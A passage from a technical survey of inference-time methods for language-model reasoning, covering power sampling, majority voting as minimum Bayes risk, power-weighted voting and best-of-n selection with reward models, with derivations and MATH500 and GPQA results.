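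Later papers found weaknesses in the sampler. Zhou and colleagues point out that a reasoning trace contains a few consequential choices, such as the method of proof, and many tokens that carry them out. If the method is chosen at token 50 of a 1,000-token trace, only one random position in twenty is early enough to change it, so most proposals rewrite details. They instead pick positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen, and report better accuracy across MATH500, HumanEval, GPQA and AIME. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also concentrate on uncertain positions and skip blocks that contain none. They drop a correction factor from the acceptance rule, so their sampler would not be exact even with unlimited steps, but they measured the effect and found it negligible.

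In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that Karan and Du's implementation is not exact either. When it regenerates part of a finished trace, it writes no further than the trace's current end. It can therefore shorten a trace but never lengthen it again, whereas the exact rule would reject a change that cannot be undone. In their two-token example, the sampler eventually produces only one-token outputs, although the target gives a third of its weight to two-token ones. How much this matters in practice is unclear, since Karan and Du's power samples averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for plain sampling.

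### Faster approximations

The Metropolis–Hastings sampler is slow because it runs a long chain of steps, each of which has to wait for the previous one. Ji and colleagues replace the chain with an estimate of the look-ahead factor ζ. At each step, their program takes eight candidates. For each candidate, it draws eight trial continuations from the base model, raises their probabilities to the power α − 1, and averages the results. It then samples a candidate in proportion to p^α times this estimate, after a statistical correction for the small number of trials. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 for Metropolis–Hastings, and solved 75.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 74.8. Majority voting over 16 plain answers, which needs no look-ahead, solved 78.9 per cent.

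*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) instead samples 64 traces in parallel at temperature 1/α and weights each one to correct for the difference between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution. For every new token, the program multiplies a trace's weight by Σ p(v)^α over the whole vocabulary. This sum is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain of the next token and much smaller where many tokens are plausible, so a trace loses weight where the model is uncertain. Every 64 tokens, the program checks whether a few traces hold most of the weight and, if so, copies the heavy traces and drops the light ones. At the end it returns one trace, chosen at random in proportion to the weights.

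Azizi and colleagues prove that 1/α is the best temperature for sampling the traces. It is the only rule without look-ahead under which the change in a trace's weight does not depend on which token the program draws. On MATH500, the method took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as plain sampling, compared with 16 to 28 times for Metropolis–Hastings, and was slightly more accurate. It is fast because a graphics processor can generate all 64 traces at once, but the processor still has to compute them all.

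Their tests also show how much the HumanEval scores depend on the set-up. Phi-3.5-mini solved 51.8 per cent of the problems with plain sampling, whereas Karan and Du had measured 21.3 per cent. It solved 62.8 per cent with Metropolis–Hastings and 65.9 per cent with low-temperature sampling, so the tests did not reproduce the largest gain in Karan and Du's table.

### The model's own probability as a reward

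The power distribution is an instance of the formula for maximising a reward at a price β per nat of distance from the model. Talwar and colleagues choose the reward

r(y) = β(α − 1) · log p(y).

Then p · exp(r/β) = p · p^(α−1) = p^α, so the optimum is the power distribution for any value of β. In effect, power sampling has the same objective as reinforcement learning that rewards a model for writing text to which the original model assigns high probability.

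The score thus comes entirely from the model, but the target distribution differs from the model's own. For the six traces with α = 4, the target lies 0.38 nats from plain sampling, and the average log-probability of a trace rises from −1.67 to −1.36. No other distribution within that distance of plain sampling has a higher average. The procedure therefore fully achieves its own objective, even though it halves the chance of a correct trace.

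Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out when this happens. Let P(α) be the chance that a trace drawn from the power distribution is correct:

P(α) = Σ p(y)^α over the correct traces / Σ p(y)^α over all traces.

The derivative of p^α with respect to α is p^α · log p. Applying the quotient rule shows that the derivative of P is the covariance, under the power distribution, between correctness (1 or 0) and log-probability. Since correctness takes only two values, this equals

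dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct traces minus that of the wrong ones. Raising the power helps as long as the correct traces are on average more probable than the wrong ones for the same problem, and hurts otherwise. In our example at α = 1, the correct traces average −1.77 and the wrong ones −1.57. The derivative is therefore about −0.05, and accuracy falls from the start.

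This makes the question about sharpening measurable for each problem. MATH500 was the only benchmark where Zenn and Geiping found that the more probable traces for the same problem tended to be the correct ones, so we should expect power sampling to do best there.

Even there, the best power varies from problem to problem. Xiao and colleagues ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler on 20 MATH500 problems with powers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy peaked only at 16 on one problem, was already perfect at 2 on another, and peaked in between on others. Average accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with a power of 4 for every problem than with the best power for each, and 13 points lower with a power of 2. Part of this gap is noise, since they picked each problem's best power after the fact from only a few answers. Their method adjusts the power for each problem, using agreement among the sampled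 answers as a proxy for correctness.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar and colleagues examine three of these samplers: Metropolis–Hastings, Ji and colleagues' method and Power-SMC. Each would draw from the power distribution if it had unlimited computation. Talwar and colleagues argue that at realistic budgets each amounts to a search that keeps the most probable candidates, and that none comes close to sampling from the power distribution.

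Metropolis–Hastings runs into trouble because the log-probabilities of two candidate blocks typically differ by tens of nats. If we again assume that the candidates are plain samples, the program accepts one that is 20 nats less probable with probability e⁻²⁰ at power 2 and e⁻⁶⁰ at power 4. In practice, it never accepts such a candidate at either power, so the exact power hardly matters. When Talwar and colleagues ran the sampler for 400 steps, it behaved increasingly like a simple climb towards higher probability as the power increased, and it stayed stuck for long periods. This fits Karan and Du's observation that accuracy changes little for powers above 2.

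Ji and colleagues' estimate of the look-ahead factor has a similar weakness. It averages terms whose logarithms can differ by hundreds, so the most probable of the eight trial continuations almost entirely determines the result.

In Power-SMC, the weights concentrate on a few traces. In one run with 64 traces, the effective number of traces (a measure that falls when a few hold most of the weight) dropped to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the surviving traces at the end had only six distinct beginnings. On one MATH500 problem, the outputs also had almost the same log-probability at powers of 1.5, 2 and 4, although samples from the power distribution should become more probable as the power rises. Azizi and colleagues reduced the problem by raising the power gradually over the first 100 tokens, which improved accuracy by about two points.

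If these methods work by keeping probable traces, a simple rule that selects probable traces should work as well. Talwar and colleagues tested three such rules, each with 16 traces at a temperature of 1/4. The first returns the trace with the highest total log-probability, and the second returns the trace with the highest average log-probability per token. The third acts during generation, keeping the four most probable partial traces every 64 tokens and copying them to restore the number to 16. The table gives the MATH500 results in per cent, along with those of Power-RLOO, a model that Talwar and colleagues trained to match the power distribution.

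| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best of 16, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best of 16, average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best of 16 with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Power-RLOO | no result | 78.4 | 43.6 |

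The rule with copying scores within a point of Power-SMC for all three models. This is good evidence that the exact weights in Power-SMC contribute little on MATH500, since there is no reason to expect the simpler rule to sample from the power distribution. It is weaker evidence that ordinary best-of-n is enough, because choosing by average log-probability recovers only about half of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling for the base model and Phi-3.5-mini.

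The row for total log-probability matters most for the likelihood question, because this rule returns the most probable of the sampled traces. On the base model it does no better than low-temperature sampling. Ji and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the most probable of 32 answers was correct 68.4 per cent of the time and a single low-temperature answer 69.0 per cent. The rules that do better compare traces by average log-probability per token, or compare unfinished traces of mostly equal length, and both largely avoid the bias towards short outputs. Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling works by extracting sequences that the base model already considers likely, but their results support this only if "likely" means likely for a sequence's length.

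Other results favour the samplers. In Azizi and colleagues' tests on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA, Power-SMC beat the most probable of 64 independent answers in all six comparisons, by 4.5 and 4.7 points on MATH500. Part of the gap may be due to length bias, because they selected answers by total log-probability, which tends to favour shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-n at least as many tokens as their improved Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which still scored higher in most settings. Both findings are compatible with Talwar and colleagues' main claim, because a search that revises or replaces traces during generation can beat selection among finished traces without sampling from its target distribution.

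### Training a model to match the target

Results from poor samplers don't show whether the power distribution itself is a good target, so Talwar and colleagues tried to reach it by training. Power-RLOO trains a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning, using the log-probability reward above, and keeps the original model fixed. The program always samples the new model at temperature 1/α, which supplies the low-temperature part of the target, so the added weights only have to learn the look-ahead factor. Training proceeds in stages, with powers of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.

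An advantage of this approach is that progress is measurable. The training loss equals the KL divergence from the power distribution minus log Z, and log Z stays constant during training, so a falling loss means the model is getting closer to the target. The loss doesn't show how much distance remains, because log Z is unknown. The samples matched the theory in one respect, becoming more probable as the power increased.

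For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO scored highest on both benchmarks. It reached 78.4 per cent on MATH500, against 76.9 for Power-SMC, and 41.0 per cent on GPQA, where no other method exceeded 36.5. For Phi-3.5-mini, it scored three points below Power-SMC on MATH500 and about the same as low-temperature sampling on GPQA. In Talwar and colleagues' results, Power-RLOO beats best-of-n by average log-probability on GPQA for both models, although they write the opposite. Matching the target more closely therefore helped Qwen but not Phi. Talwar and colleagues suggest that sharpening needs a model already well suited to the task, which agrees with the condition Xiao and colleagues derived.

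Training failed on the base model. Its outputs collapsed to very short ones, as expected from the length bias, and Talwar and colleagues report no score. They argue that the samplers avoid this collapse because they never reach the power distribution, and that the instruction-trained models avoid it because they learned in earlier training how long an answer should be. A single failed run could have other causes, such as unstable training. Still, the failure is some evidence against the claim that base models already assign high probability to good reasoning, since the most faithful attempt to extract such reasoning from a base model produced nothing usable.

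With a weaker power, α = 1.5, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved more MATH500 problems than the original when both had many attempts at each problem. Higher powers reduced this number. Mild sharpening may make correct traces that plain sampling rarely finds more likely, but strong sharpening removes variety.

The study is small. Its models have at most about 7 billion parameters, and its outputs are capped at 1,564 tokens, about half of Karan and Du's limit. Every run used the same random seed. A difference of 1.5 points on 500 problems could easily be chance, as could most of the differences on GPQA's 198 questions. Power-SMC is the only existing sampler in the accuracy tests, so the evidence against Metropolis–Hastings and Scalable Power Sampling comes from how they behave rather than from a direct comparison of scores. Current reasoning models also write traces many times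 longer than those tested. Differences in total log-probability grow with length, so longer traces should make the power distribution harder to reach and strengthen its preference for short outputs.

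## Voting on final answers

Mode search and power sampling both compare whole traces, which disadvantages correct solutions that can be worded in many ways. When a problem has a short final answer, a program can avoid this by comparing only the answers.

Majority voting has three steps. The program draws n traces independently from the model, usually by temperature sampling. It extracts the final answer from each, counting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as one answer. It then returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the traces agree on it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method as a replacement for greedy decoding, and many papers call it self-consistency.

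### What the vote converges to

Let P(a) be the total probability of an answer a:

P(a) = Σ p(y), summed over all traces y that end in a.

Each draw produces the answer a with probability P(a), the total probability of all traces that end in a. As the number of draws n grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches P(a), and the vote returns the answer with the largest P(a) unless answers tie for first place. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves this and shows that the expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast. Nobody can compute P(a) directly for a real model, because too many traces end in the same answer, but the share of votes for a estimates it.

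In our running example, traces B, C and D all lead to the answer 5, and their probabilities add up to 0.50. The answer 7 has 0.30, 3 has 0.16 and 9 has 0.04. With enough votes the program returns 5, which is correct, although the most probable trace leads to 7.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how many votes are enough. If the model can give m different answers, and the most probable one leads the runner-up by a margin γ, then n votes return the leader with probability at least

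1 − (m − 1) · exp(−nγ²/2).

Here m is 4 and γ is 0.20, so 300 votes return the answer 5 at least 99 per cent of the time. The bound is conservative, since a normal approximation gives about 99 per cent with only 100 votes. Because the bound depends on the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

Voting thus also searches for a mode, but of the distribution over answers. This removes much of what made the most probable trace unreliable, because all correct derivations count towards one answer, and a wrong answer can win only if the model gives it more often than the right one. Long derivations are also no longer at a disadvantage, because their probabilities add up.

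### Voting as minimum Bayes risk

Statisticians have a general rule for choosing an output under uncertainty, minimum Bayes risk. The user first specifies a gain G(y, y′), which says how good it would be to return y′ if the right output were y. The rule then treats the model's distribution as a description of what the right output might be, and returns the y′ with the highest expected gain:

Σ p(y) · G(y, y′), summed over all outputs y.

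The name comes from an equivalent version that minimises expected loss. In practice, a program estimates the sum from samples and chooses y′ from a limited set of candidates.

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) show in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that both kinds of mode search are special cases of this rule. If the gain is 1 when y and y′ are identical and 0 otherwise, the expected gain of y′ is its probability p(y′), so the rule returns the most probable trace. If the gain is instead 1 whenever the two final answers match, the expected gain of y′ is the total probability of its answer, and the rule becomes majority voting. In our example, trace A has an expected gain of 0.30 under both definitions, while B rises from 0.20 under the first to 0.50 under the second, and C and D also rise to 0.50.

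Voting therefore differs from a search for probable traces in its gain. The user sets the gain by deciding which differences between outputs matter. The gain contains no information about which answer is correct, so the vote still relies on the model's probabilities for that.

This view also explains why self-consistency worked better in an early experiment with sampled traces than with beam search outputs. Bertsch and colleagues point out that plain samples estimate the model's probabilities without bias, while beam search outputs do not. Other gains extend the idea to outputs without a short answer. For programs, the gain can be 1 if two programs behave the same way when executed. For translations, it can be an overlap score, although the chosen output then reflects the score's faults. With BLEU, for instance, the rule tends to choose translations that are too short.

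### How much voting helps

The best-known early result is for PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent with one trace to 74.4 per cent with a vote over 40 traces.

Current models start with higher accuracy on easy benchmarks, so voting can improve them less there. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models with eight votes per problem. On MATH500, the four that wrote a long reasoning trace before answering were right 95 to 96 per cent of the time with one sample and gained 1.1 points from voting. The other four started at 84 to 90 per cent and gained 3.5 points. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors.

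The gains remain large on harder problems. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested three recent models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on olympiad-style mathematics and university physics. Voting among the answers from eight traces raised the models' scores by 3.5 to 12.7 points compared with using a single trace.

### Weighting the votes

A program can also give each trace a vote in proportion to its reward-model score. Wu and colleagues prove that this weighted vote converges to the answer with the largest sum of p(y) · r(y). In our example the sums are

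- 5: 0.20 · 0.60 + 0.18 · 0.70 + 0.12 · 0.80 = 0.342
- 7: 0.30 · 0.50 = 0.150
- 9: 0.04 · 0.95 = 0.038
- 3: 0.16 · 0.20 = 0.032

The answer 5 wins by a larger margin than before. Trace E has the highest score but hardly affects the result, because the language model rarely writes it.

Wu and colleagues found that weighted voting consistently beat plain voting. They suggest informally that its accuracy has a higher limit whenever the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. That can't hold for every problem. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.9 and a score of 0.5, and the right answer has probability 0.1 and a score of 1. The reward model ranks them correctly, but the weighted vote still favours the wrong answer by 0.45 to 0.10, however many traces the program draws. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves more generally that weighted voting keeps a constant loss in the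 worst case, even with an exact reward model.

A steeper weighting gives the scorer more influence. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) gives each vote weight exp(r/β). The result converges to a vote under the distribution proportional to p·exp(r/β), which maximises expected reward minus β per nat of KL divergence from p. In our example, the answer 5 wins at β = 0.5 with 60 per cent of the weight. At β = 0.05, the answer 9 gets 84 per cent, because trace E outweighs all the others. Lowering β thus moves the procedure gradually from voting towards choosing a single trace by its score.

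### When the most probable answer is wrong

If a wrong answer has the largest total probability, more votes make the program more likely to return it. The table gives the binomial probability that a majority of votes is correct when only two answers are possible.

| Votes | Each trace correct with probability 0.6 | Each trace correct with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
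| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A benchmark contains both problems that a single trace usually gets right and problems that it usually gets wrong, so average accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) gives an example in which each problem has two possible answers, and a trace is correct with probability 0.9 on 70 per cent of the problems and 0.4 on the rest. Average accuracy is 75 per cent with one vote, 78.9 per cent with five and 74.6 per cent with 25. It approaches 70 per cent with more votes, because accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the easier problems and zero on the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is therefore wrong to state that accuracy always increases with the number of votes.

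When many answers are possible, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how often this happens, using 256 published traces for each MATH500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single trace was correct about 27 per cent of the time. Voting chose the right answer on 45 per cent of the problems after about 64 traces, and this figure hardly changed with more traces. More than half of the traces were correct on only 20 per cent of the problems, but at least one of the 256 was correct on 88 per cent. On the 43 per cent of problems where the model found the right answer but the vote did not, some wrong answer was more common, so further voting cannot help.

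Voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions and still raise average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 traces for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single trace, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama. This can happen because voting has little accuracy to lose on questions where the right answer is rare, but can gain a lot where the right answer is narrowly the most common. The largest gain on a single question was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46 points.

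Agreement among the traces measures how concentrated the model's answers are, so disagreement is an unreliable way to spot the bad cases. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that the level of agreement converges to the probability of the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Among the questions with the highest agreement in Bahuguna's tests, the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama. These are small models on a very hard benchmark, so the figures probably overstate the problem for stronger models.

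However, votes sampled from a larger model may still agree on a wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, looking for errors that a model repeated in its greedy answer and all 15 sampled answers. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many fully consistent errors, or slightly more. Different models seldom shared these consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding votes from a second model may therefore help where more votes from the first cannot, although results on short factual questions are only indirect evidence about long reasoning.

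Althoubi shows that writing out reasoning affects voting in two opposite ways. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long reasoning trace using the same weights, so the comparison holds everything else fixed. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH500, the chance rose from 38 to 51 per cent. That should hurt voting, which relies on errors being scattered. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall gain from voting changed little.

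Althoubi also tried weighting votes by signals of the model's confidence, such as the log-probability of the answer, the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions and the length of the trace. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56 per cent of cases.

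### Sharpening before the vote

Power sampling and voting each improve on plain sampling, but Yang and colleagues found that sampling traces from the power distribution before voting often makes the vote worse.

In our example, squaring the sequence probabilities and rescaling them gives the answer 7 a total of 0.441 and the answer 5 a total of 0.425. The wrong answer, 7, now wins because squaring shrinks the probabilities of the three correct traces before they are added up.

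For their main tests, Yang and colleagues drew eight traces per problem at temperature 1 instead of sampling from the power distribution, and chose each token from the 50 most probable. They multiplied each trace's vote by p(y)^(α−1), the standard correction for estimating a vote under p^α from samples of p. With α = 4, each vote's weight was the cube of the trace's probability.

The benchmarks were BigCodeBench (1,140 programming tasks), LiveAoPSBench (498 olympiad-level mathematics problems) and PHYSICS (503 university-level problems). Programs have no short answer to count, so ModeX replaced vote counting on BigCodeBench. It picks a typical program from a map of similarities between the programs. The table gives the scores in per cent, and SoftSat is the proposed fix.

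| Benchmark and model | One trace | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
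| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine settings, including all six where answers could be counted. The largest drop was 18.5 points, for Nemotron on LiveAoPSBench.

They attribute the losses to two causes. The first, coverage mismatch, is the effect in our example. Raising probabilities to a power favours traces that are individually likely, whereas a vote depends on the combined probability of all the traces that reach an answer. The mismatch can occur even when correct traces gain probability overall. Suppose one wrong trace has probability 0.30, two correct traces have 0.25 and 0.15, and 30 different wrong answers have 0.01 each. Squaring raises the right answer's share from 0.40 to 0.48 and the main wrong answer's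 from 0.30 to 0.51, both at the expense of the scattered answers, so the vote changes from right to wrong. In a representative setting, Yang and colleagues found that the average share of correct traces rose from 0.433 to 0.464, while the right answer's lead over its strongest rival fell from 0.132 to −0.072. A single draw would then be correct more often, and several draws would be more likely to include a correct one, but the vote would do worse.

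The second cause, dose mismatch, is that the same power changes some problems far more than others. At α = 4, if two traces differ by 0.1 in log-probability, the weighting changes their ratio by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. If they differ by 10, the factor is e³⁰, about 10¹³. For powers close to 1, the KL divergence from the model is approximately

(α − 1)²/2 · Var(log p(y)),

where the variance is over the model's own traces for that problem. A power that barely affects one problem can therefore put nearly all the weight on a single trace in another. This helps to explain why Xiao and colleagues found that the best power varied so much between problems.

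SoftSat addresses both causes by replacing a trace's log-probability with its rank u among the traces for the same problem, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight of a trace is exp(β·s(u)), with

s(u) = 1 − (1 − min(u/m, 1))².

Yang and colleagues set m = 0.75 and β = 1. The weight rises quickly for traces of middling rank and is constant over the top quarter, so no trace can dominate merely because it is much more probable than the rest. Because the weights depend on rank, they also span the same range for every problem. In our example, the answer 5 gets a share of 0.50 and the answer 7 gets 0.35, so the right answer wins again.

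SoftSat beat plain voting in five settings, tied in one and lost by at most one point in the other three. It repairs power weighting more than it improves on voting. The method also rescales the weights to average 1 and sets a minimum of 0.75. For eight traces with different probabilities, the weights run only from 0.75 to about 1.15. Such weights can settle ties but almost never overturn a lead of even one vote. SoftSat thus avoids power weighting's losses largely by staying close to the plain vote. This is consistent with Althoubi's failure to improve on plain voting with confidence signals.

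The large losses may also be due more to having only eight samples than to the power distribution. If the log-probabilities of whole traces differ by tens of nats, as those of candidate blocks did in Talwar and colleagues' analysis, the cubed weights give one trace nearly all the votes, and the method returns the answer of the most probable of the eight. That would also explain why Nemotron scored below a single random trace on two benchmarks, since selecting by total log-probability favours short outputs.

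Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with power samples on 1,118 questions that require several steps of reasoning. Eight separate runs of Power-SMC and one weighted run gave the same answer 99.55 per cent of the time. But the weighted run used traces that Power-SMC had already steered towards the power distribution, rather than plain samples like those behind the table. Both methods were also right on about 91 per cent of the questions, so agreement was likely anyway. The coverage argument holds for the exact power distribution, as the worked examples show, but no one has measured the size of the loss there.

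## Choosing the best of n traces with a reward model

If a language model's most frequent answer is wrong, more votes cannot correct it, but a score from outside the model may. Best-of-n samples n independent traces and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. The language model's sequence probability determines which traces are likely to be sampled, but it is not used to choose among them.

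### The distribution of the highest-scoring trace

Let U(y) be the probability that a plain sample scores no higher than trace y, and L(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two traces have the same score, U(y) − L(y) is the sequence probability p(y). Since the draws are independent, all n score no higher than y with probability U(y)^n, and all n score lower with probability L(y)^n. The program returns y when the first of these happens and the second does not, so

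q(y) = U(y)^n − L(y)^n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any model with a finite number of possible outputs. The table applies the result to our six traces with n = 4, listed from lowest score to highest.

| Trace | Score | p(y) | L(y) | U(y) | q(y) at n = 4 | q(y)/p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
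| A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| B (correct) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.145 | 0.72 |
| C (correct) | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.308 | 1.71 |
| D (correct) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.351 | 2.93 |
| E (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.151 | 3.77 |

The program now returns a correct trace with probability 0.80, compared with 0.50 for plain sampling. It returns E with probability 0.15, and A or F with probability 0.04. The average score rises from 0.56 to 0.75, so best-of-n optimises its outside score.

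A real trace of several hundred tokens is so improbable that U and L are almost equal. The distribution is then very close to

q(y) = p(y) · n · U(y)^(n−1),

which is the form used by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Likelihood is still a factor in this formula. At n = 4, the sequence probability of a trace near the top of the ranking is multiplied by almost 4, and that of a trace in the middle by 0.5. Two traces with nearly the same rank keep nearly the same ratio of probabilities that they had under the model.

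### Win rate and divergence

A common measure of how strongly best-of-n selects is its win rate, the probability that its output scores higher than a single trace sampled without selection, with ties counted as half. Suppose we draw n + 1 traces and give n of them to best-of-n. If no scores tie, the highest-scoring trace is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

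The second figure is the KL divergence from the model. For a plain sample, U(y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if every trace is very improbable. For the best of n samples, it has the density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(q/p) under q, and *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) derives it in one line:

KL(q‖p) = log n + (n − 1) · E[log U] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

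because the average of log U under that density is −1/n. With four draws, the win rate is 0.80 and the divergence 0.64 nats. With 1,000 draws, they are 0.999 and 5.91.

Both formulas depend on the reward model only through its ranking of traces, and they hold for any ranking without ties. If we gave every possible trace a fixed random number as its score, best-of-n would still have a win rate of n/(n + 1) against plain sampling by that score. It would also shift the output distribution just as far from the model's, but on average it would be no more likely to return a correct answer. A high win rate therefore shows that the search optimises its score, but not whether traces with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

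### Why the divergence formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers have treated it as the exact value. They also prove that the divergence can be much lower than this bound when a few outputs hold most of the probability.

To see why, we can lay the traces out along a line from 0 to 1 in increasing order of score, giving each an interval as long as its probability. Plain sampling picks a random point and returns the trace whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n random points and returns the trace at the rightmost one. The KL divergence of the rightmost point's distribution from that of a single random point is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. All the points in an interval give the same trace, and merging outcomes in this way never increases a KL divergence and usually lowers it. The reduction is tiny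 if every trace has a tiny probability, but it can be large if one trace is very probable.

For our six traces, the formula is nearly right at first and then fails completely.

| n | Probability of returning E | Win rate | n/(n + 1) | KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
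| 100 | 0.98 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 3.11 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 3.22 | 5.91 |

Once the program almost always returns E, and so is almost always wrong, further draws change very little. The divergence levels off at log(1/0.04), or about 3.2 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate levels off at 0.98, because a plain sample is also E 4 per cent of the time, which produces a tie.

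Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's accuracy depends on n times the model's probability of the returned output. The formula is accurate when this product is far below 1, but its error can be arbitrarily large when the product is far above 1. They also prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For traces with a probability of about 10⁻²³, this bound is negligible at any realistic n.

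The formula also requires that scores rarely tie, so it can still fail on some reasoning problems. Beirami and colleagues' simplest example has two equally probable outputs, with scores of 0 and 1. The divergence from the model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The same limit applies to a unit test that half of a model's programs pass, even if each program is extremely improbable, because the test only distinguishes programs that pass from those that fail. Once the sample includes a program that passes, more draws can't improve the choice. In general, selecting with a test whose pass rate is s can move the output distribution at most log(1/s) nats from the model's.

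The divergence can also rise in steps. In another of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off near log 4, about 1.4 nats, once the program almost always returns the best of the four common outputs. It rises again towards 9.2 nats only at around 10,000 draws, when the rare output starts to appear.

Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate of the divergence, based on the probability ε of the returned output, which the language model provides. The estimate is close to the usual formula when nε is small and approaches log(1/ε) when nε is large. They tested it on Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-trained model, with the response's log-probability as the score. For short factual prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the usual formula was already far too high at about 20 draws, while the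 new estimate stayed close to a tighter upper bound. Published comparisons that rely on the usual formula are therefore unfair to best-of-n, because they overstate the divergence at which it achieves its scores.

### Best-of-n and the regularised optimum

For a given divergence from the model, the distribution proportional to p·exp(r/β) has the highest possible average score. Best-of-n looks different, but we can put it in the same form by writing its distribution as

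q(y) = n · p(y) · exp( (n − 1) · log U(y) ).

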